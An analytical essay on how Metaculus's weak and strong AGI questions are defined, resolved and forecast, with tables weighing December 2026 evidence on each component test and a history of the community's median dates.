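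Release date is indeed a large part of the explanation. In Zhu's data, it alone accounts for about half of the variation in models' positions on the main factor. When Krakauer adjusted each score for the model's release date, the share explained by the main factor fell from 90% to 77%, so a strong common factor remained among models of the same age. Zhu made a similar adjustment and the share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the drop could have been due to chance.

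The factor may also be weakening as developers specialise. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, Krakauer's main factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks. For models from September 2024 onwards, it explained 64%. That drop would be important if it held for more models, but the 64% figure comes from only four.

Psychologists have similar arguments about *g*. Some think it reflects a real property of the brain, such as efficient processing. Others think it is only a useful summary, which appears because different tests draw on overlapping skills or because skills help each other develop. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who are good at running also tend to be better than average at swimming and throwing, so a general fitness factor would emerge from their results. That would not mean a fit person could live at the bottom of the sea, because a general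 factor covers only the kinds of task that went into it.

A more basic problem is that a correlation compares test-takers with one another rather than with a fixed standard. Suppose every language model is excellent at exams and poor at managing a long project, but the models that are best at exams are also slightly less poor at projects. The two sets of scores would correlate almost perfectly, even though no model could manage a project. Ilić and Gignac make a related distinction between "AGI", which most people use to mean a high level of ability, and a general factor, which is a pattern that can appear among weak test-takers as well as strong ones.

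### Would the system do well on other tasks?

Zhu tested a version of this directly. Four of the twelve benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or jobs that require a model to use tools over several steps. Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark at a time and predicted them from a simple average of the other eleven. The average explained 77% of the variation. A more detailed summary with three factors explained 81%.

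That is a strong result for a crude average, and it suggests that test scores help predict scores on tests of a different kind. But the average still included the other three economic benchmarks, which made the prediction easier. The typical error was about half a standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average model and one that scores higher than 69% of the others. Zhu also notes that predicting one benchmark from others doesn't show how a model would do in a real job.

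Studies of how models learn bear more directly on Chollet's objection, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games before launch. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Chollet wrote in 2019 that modern AI systems could handle only small variations on what they had seen, and Astra's performance on unfamiliar games goes well beyond that.

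In July, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, reported a much less impressive result. Models played *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game, up to 30 times. They had the rulebook, could take notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. An experienced human player could complete 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower, and none improved with practice.

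The models hardly experimented, trying few types of deck even though 80% of the games were for learning and the choice of cards before each game can double the achievable score. They lost an average of about 2.1 cards per round to a penalty called fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A detailed strategy guide gained them only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more specific guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

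All three models are older than Astra, so Astra might do better. The games also differ, since ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and clear goals, while a session of *Earthborne Rangers* takes a person two to four hours and mastering it can take dozens of sessions. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of AGI, partly because the real world is much more open-ended than its games. Neither bundle tests whether a system can improve at a complicated job over several weeks, which may be quite a separate ability from learning a puzzle quickly.

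### Passing without generality, and generality without passing

A false pass would occur if a system that most people would not call AGI caused a question to resolve. For example, a system could pass all four weak tests even though it cannot be trusted with a six-month project. A pronoun question takes seconds, an SAT mathematics section took 80 minutes, and a Loebner conversation in the contest's last years lasted at most 25 minutes. *Montezuma's Revenge* takes longer, but the game has one goal and its rules never change.

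Assembling the strong question's model car would take a person several days, but a manual breaks the work into small steps and shows what each should look like. Long projects are often difficult because they have no such manual. Someone has to find out what the client wants, choose what to do next and notice when an earlier decision was a mistake. A system that kept repeating its mistakes, as the models did in *Earthborne Rangers*, could pass the strong bundle and still be a bad project manager.

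One Manifold market is about whether the strong question is too weak, and its creator had this kind of failure in mind. The creator's rough guide is that a system isn't general if something fundamental would always stop it from running a company, developing new medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war. A system that only needed more computing power or resources to do these things would still count.

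The opposite error is a false failure, in which a system transforms the economy while the question stays open. The unified-system clause alone could cause one. A company might run hundreds of specialised models for chemistry, software, and planning that together do most of its research. Their effect on the world could be enormous, but the collection would count as "cobbled together" under the criteria, and perhaps no single model would pass all the tests.

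A technicality in one component could have the same result. A system might do every kind of office work well but refuse to claim that it was human, score 89% on APPS because faulty test cases rejected correct programs, or lack a robot that could build the car.

Making the bundle stricter reduces false passes but tends to increase false failures, because a powerful system might fail any added condition for an irrelevant reason. A government that wants early warning of powerful AI should worry more about false failures, while a journalist who intends to announce that AGI has arrived should worry more about false passes.

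### A marker instead of a definition

The best defence of a bundle accepts most of these criticisms. Aguirre wanted to narrow down a date, so passing the tests only has to happen at about the same time as the change people care about, even if it does not amount to general intelligence. Similarly, many countries let people vote at 18 because age is easy to check and roughly matches the good judgment lawmakers wanted, even though a birthday does not cause it.

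The common-factor studies partly support this defence. If most abilities improve together, a few can serve as a marker for the rest, and it doesn't matter much which ones the author picks. Overlap between the tests therefore makes a bundle more useful as a marker, even though it weakens the bundle as proof of generality.

Fast progress also makes an error in the pass mark less serious. Krakauer found that scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU and 34 on competition mathematics. At those rates, a pass mark set five points too low would be reached about seven months early on MMLU and about two months early on mathematics. Forecasters on the weak question are uncertain by several years, so an error of that size would hardly matter.

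The defence works less well for a component that does not improve along with the others. A bundle resolves on the date of its last pass, so a single slow component can make the marker late. The factor studies mainly cover written tests, so they provide no evidence about the components most likely to be slow.

A marker can also become unreliable once something important depends on it. If a law or a contract used the same bundle, a company might train its model specifically to pass, or put off the last test for as long as that suited it.

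Nobody can yet check how well either bundle marks the arrival of AGI, because there is no independent measure of AGI to compare it with. People could instead compare it with a more specific threshold, such as AI completing half of all paid remote work. If a system passed the weak bundle in 2027 and AI reached that threshold in 2028, the bundle would have been a useful marker for remote work. If AI didn't reach the threshold until 2040, anyone who had planned around the weak question's date would have prepared more than a decade too soon.

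## Settling the question when a required test has not been held

Some of the required tests, such as the two-hour Turing test or a run of APPS with a current model, may not take place for years, because nobody is responsible for running them. Both Metaculus questions can resolve without them, but only if people whose word the resolution criteria accept are willing to say that a system could pass.

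### The steps in order

A resolver who thinks a system might qualify could proceed as follows:

1. Name one system, including its version and harness.
2. Find out whether its developers have stated that it can meet every component.
3. If they haven't, collect demonstrations by that system for each component.
4. Where a demonstration is missing, ask someone to run the test, or check whether the criteria accept a similar one.
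5. If the answer is still in doubt, put the case to the question's author and two AI experts.
6. If the system qualifies, find the date on which somebody first described it in public.
7. If it doesn't qualify, leave the question open.

Naming one system at the start avoids the mistake in Mollick's tally, which combined results from different models.

### Three routes to a resolution

Metaculus' weak and strong AGI questions can both resolve through a demonstration or a statement by the developers. In Our World in Data's 2023 copy of the weak question, the question's author and two AI experts vote only to settle disputes. The strong question can also resolve through such a vote, and it resolves by whichever of the three comes first.

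This difference may matter little in practice. The weak question requires a dispute about a system before a vote, but a public argument about GPT-6 Astra would probably be enough. Neither text specifies who can call a vote, what evidence the voters need or how soon they must decide. The author has one of the three votes and chooses the other two voters.

Only administrators can formally resolve a question, so they would presumably act on the vote. They might also have to replace Aguirre or Barnett if either could not take part. For some important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to settle the question, and may choose a substitute if a member is unavailable. The AGI questions don't use that term, but the same solution would make sense for them.

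The components mostly describe abilities. The weak question, for instance, requires a system "able to reliably pass" a Turing test, so it need not have passed one. A demonstration is one kind of evidence of that ability. The developers can also state that their system "is able to satisfy these criteria", which would settle the question even if nobody had held any of the tests. A committee could also conclude from indirect evidence that the system meets the criteria.

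The question texts don't cover mixed evidence, such as a company vouching for its model's exam results while outside researchers run the Turing test. On a narrow reading, this evidence completes neither route, and the capitalized "ALL" in the strong question's description of a demonstration supports that reading. But it would be odd to reject evidence that is good enough for each component just because it came from two sources. The committee could accept the combination on the strong question, and a vote could accept it on the weak one if anybody objected.

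### Did the AGI claims of September 2026 count?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he answered, "I think it might be about this model."

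Brockman is OpenAI's president, so he can speak for the developers. But his "might" does not express confidence, and he did not mention any of the tests. Meeting OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, would not imply passing them either, because a system could outperform people at most paid work without being able to pass as human or build a model car.

Jensen Huang was much more definite, declaring that AGI had arrived. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes his post, which also mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were "coming online next". Nvidia supplied the chips but did not develop the model, so Huang's statement cannot settle either question. He also had an obvious commercial interest. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*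 (2026) contrasts his post with a call the same day by OpenAI's chief scientist for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Nvidia's definition is closer to the bundles than OpenAI's. It requires top scores on professional certifications and standardized tests in many fields, so a system that met it would probably do well on the SAT and MMLU. It does not cover conversation, video games or robots.

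Astra's results on ARC Prize's games did not supply the missing evidence either. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that the games measure only a very specific part of AGI, and argued that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

OpenAI could settle the weak question, without mentioning Metaculus, by announcing that Astra can reach the pass mark on each of the four tests under the stated conditions. Since a company benefits from such claims, a resolver could reasonably ask for the supporting results before calling the statement credible. But OpenAI may be reluctant to publicize how well its model impersonates people.

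Metaculus also asked whether OpenAI would claim within 30 days of GPT-5's release that the model was AGI, and resolved the question as "no". A question that depends only on a claim doesn't need a Turing test, but it can still be hard to settle. If the same question had been about Astra, the resolver would have had to decide whether Brockman's personal belief counted as a claim by OpenAI.

### Which date counts

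Both questions resolve to the date when the system and its capabilities were first publicly described, so the decision that it qualifies can come later. If voters decided in 2028 that Astra had met the weak question's criteria, the question could resolve to September 2026.

This rule is sensible because forecasters are supposed to predict progress in AI, not how quickly a committee decides. A slow, careful decision also does less harm under this rule, since a delay doesn't change the answer.

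The phrase "and its capabilities" leaves some doubt about the date, though. OpenAI described Astra on 3 September 2026, and Krug reported the *Montezuma's Revenge* run later that month. If somebody then showed in June 2027 that Astra could pass a Loebner-type test, a strict resolver might choose June 2027, when the public first had a description of all four abilities. 3 September is probably the better choice, because under the criteria the judgment comes after the description, and the first report doesn't have to prove that the system would pass.

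The resolution date depends on which version of a system could pass all the tests. If only a specially trained version of Astra could, the question would resolve to the date when the public first heard of that version, even if the original model had been available for a year.

### Other questions that depend on the answer

Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. In a 2026 listing, forecasters expected 39.7% of Americans to have jobs then and the world economy to be growing by 7.41% a year, and they gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct. No one can score these forecasts until the date of AGI is settled.

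Backdating could cause the five-year period to end before forecasters know it has begun. If Metaculus decided in June 2033 that AGI had arrived in April 2028, the period would have ended in April 2033, two months before the decision.

Another question in the listing is how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. The median was 28.1 months, with half of the probability between 8.45 and 117. If superintelligent AI appeared in September 2028 and weak AGI dated from Astra's release, the answer would be 24 months, close to the median. If weak AGI instead dated from a new system announced in March 2028, the answer would be six months, and most forecasts would look much too long.

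A smaller Metaculus question is about how many years will separate the "silver" Turing test from AGI. In October 2025, the median forecast was 1.33 years, from 41 forecasters. Resolving the question requires two dates, and both depend on tests that nobody is obliged to hold.

### How similar questions ended

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) opened after the contest had ended. Five people forecast on it, with a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 14 March 2025, most likely because nobody was left to award the medal. One of the site's uses of "ambiguous" is for questions whose expected source of information has disappeared, and the prize's organizers were the only possible source. Annulment might seem a better fit in one respect, since the facts were clear and the question's main assumption had failed.

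This precedent doesn't require the same outcome for the weak question, because anyone can hold a test of the Loebner type.

Metaculus' question *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* was much more popular, with 791 forecasters. In December 2024 it was closed to forecasts and awaiting resolution, with the community prediction at 60%. Either resolution would help show how the administrators apply the silver standard. But a "yes" would not settle the weak question's Turing component for every later model, and a "no" would mean only that nothing had passed by the deadline.

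Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) was about whether people could tell a substitute from real meat. The question applied only "if such a test is conducted by April 2023". Its 162 forecasters gave a 55% chance of success. Metaculus annulled it in April 2023, probably because nobody had conducted a suitable test. Annulment is the natural result when the condition of a conditional question isn't met. The AGI questions have no such condition, so the absence of a test means only that they haven't resolved yet.

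In the fourth case, a test changed while the question was open. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered four benchmarks up to September 2026. Metaculus annulled the part about FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest set in a collection of mathematics problems, but kept the other three. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the institute released a major update on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. This very probably explains the annulment, since scores on the old and corrected problems would not be comparable.

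Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* was better prepared for the same update. Under its rules, the market will use a new version if Epoch AI releases one of comparable difficulty. Traders could still argue about what counted as "comparable", but they knew in advance which version would probably be used.

Annulment is not especially rare. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a tournament for forecasting bots in which Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions, or about 9%. The AGI questions will stay open much longer than a tournament, so their assumptions have more time to fail. But they can also be settled through the developers' route or a vote, which most questions lack.

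A resolver can also apply the criteria literally, even when nearly everyone knows the result is wrong. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile out of its own airspace. North Korea launched one, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused to comment, so the exchange settled the contract as if there had been no launch.

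A bundle could have a similar problem if a clearly capable system existed but no one published its APPS score. The harm would be smaller than with the missile contract, which had a deadline, because a date question can stay open until someone publishes the score.

### Asking whether a system could pass

Manifold's play-money market *AGI When?* tries to avoid depending on whether a test is held. It resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and a system can have that ability even if nobody has tested it.

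But somebody still has to recognize the ability. One trader asked when the tests would take place and how anyone knew that existing AI wouldn't pass. Another replied that probably no test was planned, and that the market's best chance of resolving was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede their bet. A concession would be weak evidence, since Kapor might concede because he thought AI was intelligent enough, even if no existing model could imitate a person for two hours.

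In 2026 a trader sold their shares in the same market because they thought it depended on somebody bothering to make the test. They also expected developers to keep training models not to appear human, which could delay an answer by years. Read literally, the market doesn't require a test, so the first worry is mistaken, but it is reasonable to predict that a cautious resolver would wait for one. The second worry concerns the ability itself, because a model that refuses to pose as a person can't pass, even if its developer could easily train one that would.

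This suggests a distinction between a system that would pass today and one that a company could build if it wanted to. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* thought that if OpenAI could already build a weakly general system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when the company would find it worthwhile. The Metaculus criteria require the developers' statement to be about an existing system, so a company's confidence that it could build one is not enough.

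Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had a different problem. Its creator defined AGI in general terms, including the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", and made about two dozen sister markets for other years. The creator then deleted their account, so nobody could say what the definition was supposed to mean.

In April 2025 a moderator suggested that these markets follow *AGI When?* instead. Some traders objected that this would drop the requirement about learning, which they considered the best part of the definition. One warned that an AI might clearly be smart enough without anyone having run the required tests, so people would end up trading on the date of the tests. Another option was to resolve the markets as N/A, which cancels the trades. A trader opposed this because it could take back profits people had made years earlier.

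By November 2025 the moderator had disclosed a conflict of interest. Manifold's discussion shows that they had bet heavily against AGI arriving soon and expected one possible definition to be harder to satisfy than the other. They leaned towards the easier one, partly to avoid accusations of bias. The moderator was open about this, but someone with no bets would have been a better choice. The same concern applies to the Metaculus votes, because an expert who works for the developer or its main competitor has far more at stake than forecasters, who risk only their scores.

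### Wait, test, substitute, rule or annul

Waiting is the default on a "when" question, and the dating rule makes it less risky than it seems. But companies sometimes withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If a withdrawn model would have qualified, nobody can demonstrate its abilities afterwards, and the question will probably resolve to the date of a later model. Waiting also leaves people who use the forecast unsure whether it is about AI progress or about when somebody will organize a test.

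Commissioning the missing test is the best option when it is affordable. A Loebner final in the format that *On the Loebner Silver Prize* describes, with eight people and four rounds of 25 minutes, takes about 13 person-hours. Five finals would take 67 person-hours and cost less than $7,000 at $100 an hour. For the strong question, a two-hour session with ten judges and ten human participants would cost $4,000 at the same rate. There would be other expenses, but the total is small for a question with 1,900 forecasters. Organizers should announce the test beforehand and publish the result even if the system fails.

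The written tests are even cheaper, while the Ferrari test would need a robotics laboratory and probably years of work. A Turing test may also be held to settle Kurzweil's bet. One trader on *AGI When?* expects the Long Now Foundation to organize one for that purpose by 2029.

A resolver can accept a substitute when the criteria allow it, as they do for the Winograd test, the two-hour conversation and the model car. Metaculus's general policy goes a little further. The site tries to replace a defunct, obsolete or inadequate source of information with a functional equivalent. This policy might justify correcting broken test cases in APPS, but it is a weak basis for replacing APPS with a different benchmark, because anyone can still run the original.

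Sometimes another forecasting question could supply the evidence. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes, 1/200 of the weak question's limit. It was still open in November 2025. A system that met its criteria would be a very good candidate for passing the weak question's Montezuma's Revenge test, though a resolver would have to check that it had explored all 24 rooms.

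Ruling on capability without a test works best when the missing result is easy to infer. For example, a very high score on harder programming problems might imply a pass on APPS. A committee would have a much weaker basis for ruling on a two-hour Turing test. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, written when GPT-4 was new, says that even an unpractised judge could usually spot a bot within two minutes. Soon afterwards, GPT-4.5 fooled most judges in five-minute conversations. Impressions of this ability go out of date quickly, but experts might still expose the newest models easily.

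A ruling can also deter some forecasters because, as Gil points out, when an arbiter's decision is hard to predict, people have to forecast the arbiter instead of the event. Arbiters can also be unsure of their own decisions. Two people bet in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. They had not defined "regularly" or "restaurant", so they needed an arbiter, who remained uncertain even after deciding.

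Some markets name the arbiter in advance. Manifold's *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* resolved as "no" in December 2025, following the verdict of *Forbes* writer Rob Toews. This was quick and clear, but Toews was judging his own prediction. Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* relies on the bet's organizers, or on an equivalent test if the organization no longer exists. If the result is ambiguous, the moderators may decide the outcome or cancel the market.

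Annulment should be the last resort. It treats all forecasters alike, but it throws away every forecast and would leave the "five years after AGI" questions without a starting date. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving a partly true statement to a probability, such as 75% yes, but Metaculus has no equivalent for a question whose answer is a date. Annulment would be reasonable if a component became impossible to test and nobody could agree on a replacement, but not if people could hold the test next month and just haven't done so.

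### Both questions in December 2026

Astra is the natural candidate for the weak question because it is the only general model that can seriously be said to have passed the *Montezuma's Revenge* component. In the table, a "strict" reading requires evidence that matches the written conditions, while a "lenient" reading allows a resolver to infer an ability from closely related results.

| Weak question | Best evidence | Gap | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
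|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a human in 73% of five-minute games and GPT-5 in 59% of 15-minute games | Few judges used any knowledge of AI; no result for Astra | Not met | Met by the older models, likely for Astra |
| Winograd-style test | GPT-4 scored 87.5%; UNICORN, a specialised model, scored 91.3% | No score for a current general model | Not met | Probably met |
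| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 scored 700 | OpenAI supplied text instead of page images | Not met | Met |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Astra got through level 3 | No room log or playing time; doubts about pauses, prior knowledge and the harness | Not met | Possibly met |
| Unified system | Astra is a general model | No single system has results on all four tests | Not met | Probably met |

The weak question should stay open. On the strict reading, the evidence that Astra passes is inadequate for every component. On the lenient reading, a vote in Astra's favour would be defensible, but the voters would be inferring three results from other models and accepting an incomplete report for the fourth. Running the missing tests would be better, since they are fairly cheap. If Astra then passed, the question should resolve to 3 September 2026.

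The strong question has no comparable candidate, so its table shows the best result from any system.

| Strong question | Best evidence | Gap | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Judges chose GPT-5 over a human in 59% of 15-minute games | Two hours, images, audio and difficult questions | Not met | Not met |
| Robotic assembly | Two robot arms completed 11 of 15 Duplo builds with eight or nine steps | Hundreds of steps, small screws, glue and a printed manual | Not met | Not met |
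| MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.4% | Anthropic did not state which mean it used | Probably met by newer models | Met |
| APPS | GPT-4 with CodeChain scored 55.0% on interview-level problems | No score for a current model; possible faulty test cases | Not met | Probably within reach of current models |
| Unified system | Language models can direct robot controllers | No system has attempted all four tests | Not met | Not met |

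The strong question should stay open on either reading because, even if a committee were lenient about APPS, there would be no robot it could approve for the assembly test. Even a confident statement from OpenAI that Astra met the criteria would not be credible without evidence that Astra could direct the assembly of something like the Ferrari.

Forecasters can raise doubts about the wording before any candidate passes. It is better to do so while the question is open, because Metaculus demands stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria once a question has closed. For example, they could ask the administrators whether a system may pause *Montezuma's Revenge*, or whether a system that has read many walkthroughs can still count as having learned the game.

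## Reading a date forecast that rests on several tests

While both questions are open, readers can use only their forecasts. The strong question's median forecast of 15 April 2030 depends on four tests at once, which affects how much a reader can conclude from it.

### The latest of four dates

A bundle resolves only when every test in it has been passed, so its chance of resolving by a given year depends on how closely the tests are linked. If each test has an 80% chance of being passed by 2030, the bundle has at most an 80% chance of resolving by then, and less if passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others.

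| How the four tests are linked | Chance of all four by 2030 |
|---|---|
| They always succeed or fail together | 80% |
| Moderate correlation (0.5) | 56% |
| Independent | 41% |
| No two of them ever fail together | 20% |

The independent case is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In the last row, no two tests fail together, so their 20% chances of failure add up to an 80% chance that the bundle fails. The 56% figure assumes that the dates follow bell curves. The real tests probably lie between independence and perfect correlation, since general progress in AI brings all of them closer but the robot test also requires good hardware.

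For four independent, equally likely tests to have a 50% chance of all being passed by a given date, each needs about an 84% chance, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. If the four dates also have the same distribution, the bundle's median is at the 84th percentile of that distribution. For example, if each test has a median of 2028 and a 16% chance of taking until after 2032, the bundle's median is 2032, four years later than each test's. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tests, the bundle's median would be at about the 76th percentile.

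A reader can also use the forecast for the bundle to infer a minimum chance for each test, because passing all four can't be more likely than passing any one of them. A 50% chance of resolution by April 2030 therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a robot will have built the Ferrari, or something equivalent, by then. If there were an 80% chance of passing the other three tests, and the robot's success were independent of those results, the robot would need a 62.5% chance. Someone who gives the robot only a 30% chance should expect the strong question to resolve later than the community does, however capable they think language models are.

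### When one test is left

As AI systems pass the easier tests, the forecast depends more and more on the hardest one. Suppose the three software tests each have a 95% chance of being passed by 2030 and the robot test has a 40% chance. The chance that all four are passed by then is 34% if the tests are independent, and it can't exceed 40% even if they aren't. If the three software tests became certain, the 34% forecast would rise by only about six percentage points.

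For the weak question, by contrast, current models could probably pass most of the tests that nobody has run on them, so the forecast depends heavily on whether someone provides evidence and the resolver accepts it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system has the abilities, a 70% chance that somebody then demonstrates them or the developers vouch for them, and an 80% chance that the resolver accepts the evidence. The chance that the question resolves positively is then only about 50%, even though the forecaster is nearly sure that the system has the abilities.

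The October 2026 forecast gives a rough idea of how the community judged GPT-6 Astra. The forecast's lower quartile fell 20 days after Astra's release. If the question would resolve to the qualifying system's release date, forecasters gave at most a 25% chance that Astra or any earlier system would turn out to qualify. They may have doubted Astra's abilities or that anyone would run the missing tests.

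### The medians since 2020

The table's figures come from saved copies of the two question pages, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and from other people's reports at the time. Those reports are from The Decoder, a technology news site; Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023); Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026); and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A dash means no figure is available for that date.

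| Date of forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | Readers' comments from 2022 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | Readers' comments from 2022 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | – | Readers' comments from 2022 |
| March 2023 | Mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | – | The Decoder |
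| December 2024 | – | January 2032 | Metaculus |
| Around January 2025 | December 2026 | – | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony |
| January 2026 | – | November 2033 | Wiblin |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus; Longterm Wiki |
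| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |
| December 2026 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |

The 2022 comments don't name the question, but they describe it as four tests that AI had already almost passed, which fits the weak one. The early and late figures are also not strictly comparable, because the wording changed.

From March 2023 to March 2026, the weak question's median stayed between about 1.6 and 2.5 years away. This could be reasonable, even though it looks like forecasters kept postponing a deadline. Someone who sees a 30% chance of resolution in any given year will always put the median about two years ahead, and at that rate there was a 34% chance of three years passing without a resolution. By October 2026 the median was only ten months away. Astra's run through *Montezuma's Revenge* the month before is an obvious possible cause, since many people had considered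 the game the main obstacle.

The strong question's median was in April 2030 both in February 2025 and in December 2026, but in between it had moved more than three years later and back again. The median date was about five years away in February 2025 and less than three and a half years away in December 2026.

The range of plausible dates has also narrowed. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability for the strong question ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a span of almost 17 years. A year later, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, less than nine years.

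### What moved the strong question's median

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has tried to explain the recent swings. He attributes the excitement of early 2025 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They were so much better at mathematics and programming that many people expected similar gains everywhere.

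Opinion turned later that year. The models did not become much better at loosely defined tasks such as booking a flight or organizing an event. Analysts also concluded that more than two-thirds of the improvement had come from letting the models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. This is Wiblin's best explanation, but he is not very confident in it.

The next reversal began before he published. Programmers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, could complete sizeable projects with little supervision, and stronger models followed in February. An update that month to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* described opinion about AI as a cycle of boom and bust, and said the new excitement was probably going too far.

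In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin (2026) reports that the year's evidence had shortened his own forecast by about one year. He also partly withdrew his argument about the cost of thinking time, after an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that AI still completed software tasks for about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks became longer. The Metaculus median moved further than his forecast, by about three and a half years between January and December.

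These explanations fit the timing, but none of them is about a robot that can build a model car. Better programming agents might speed up robotics, and a forecaster could reasonably expect them to. Otherwise, news about programming seems like a weak reason to change a forecast that depends mainly on the robot.

The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, if new forecasters join with different views. Forecasters in 2022 quoted a rule of thumb that about √n new predictions are enough to substantially change a community forecast with n participants. The strong question had 1,437 forecasters in December 2024, so about 38 new predictions would have been enough. By late February it had gained 62 forecasters, and the median date was almost two years earlier than in December. The new forecasters could have caused much of that shift, although existing forecasters probably revised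 their dates too.

A change in platform rules is another possible cause. In June 2025 Metaculus announced changes to how it automatically withdraws predictions. If old forecasts with early dates dropped out, the median date would have moved later without any news about AI.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

Leong's post in March 2023 started an argument about what the medians meant. One reader asked why people were still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft had already claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Erich Grunewald replied by quoting the weak question's four tests. David Mathers added that such benchmarks are not very important in themselves, and that people only presume the benchmarks go along with changes they care about, such as the automation of all labour.

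In 2024, when the medians were around 2027 and 2032, Mathers had a longer exchange with a critic of the forecasts. The critic thought these dates were far too early for the criteria as written, because a judge could expose any chatbot by asking it to break its own rules, and because leading models were very unlikely to meet the limit on SAT exams in their training data.

Mathers thought both questions were badly designed, and that nobody could tell whether forecasters were going by the criteria or by their own idea of AGI. But he didn't find the dates unreasonable. Since the tests are all fairly short, someone could expect the questions to resolve soon and full automation of office work to take much longer. The critic replied that people on a forecasting site ought to read the criteria, and that it was a bad sign if they were following a general impression of progress.

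Metaculus later removed the SAT limit, so one of the critic's two reasons no longer applied. The change also meant that forecasters who had missed the limit were at no disadvantage.

In early December 2026, the strong question's page listed twelve "key factors" that users thought could change the date. They included AI funding, regulation, power supplies and a war over Taiwan, but not robotics, Turing tests or APPS. One was a link on Metaculus to a November forecast that an "intelligence explosion" would happen in 2027 after all. The list is a poor guide to careful reasoning, since in March it listed a collapse in AI funding as making the date earlier, which may be a joke or a labelling error.

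The weak question's history suggests that many forecasters read the details. Anyone who went by the headline could easily have decided in 2023 that GPT-4 was weakly general, but the median forecast stayed about two years away for the next three years. That makes more sense if forecasters had noticed the video game test and the unified-system rule. The strong question may attract more people who go by the headline, because "general AI system" sounds like AGI.

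### How earlier AI questions turned out

In an early review of 259 Metaculus questions about AI, 41 questions had a date as the answer, and seven of those had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the median forecast, and five came before the lower quartile. At first glance, this seems to show that forecasters expect events too late.

These early resolutions are largely a selection effect. If forecasters expect an event in 2040 and it happens in 2021, the question resolves and counts as early. If the event won't happen until 2060, the question stays open and isn't counted. After only a few years, nearly all the resolved questions will therefore be early ones, even if the forecasts were excellent.

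A fairer check includes the questions that were still open. The review grouped all 41 questions by how likely forecasters had thought each was to resolve by then.

| Forecast chance of resolving by the review | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

If the forecasts had been accurate, about six to eight of the 11 questions in the last three groups should have resolved, but only four had. That suggests events came slightly later than forecasters expected, though the sample is small and one of the open questions arguably should have resolved.

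The yes-or-no questions showed the same pattern. Forecasters' probabilities implied that about 17 of 41 developments would happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If those probabilities were accurate and the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be about 2.5%. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because one slow year for AI can affect many questions at once.

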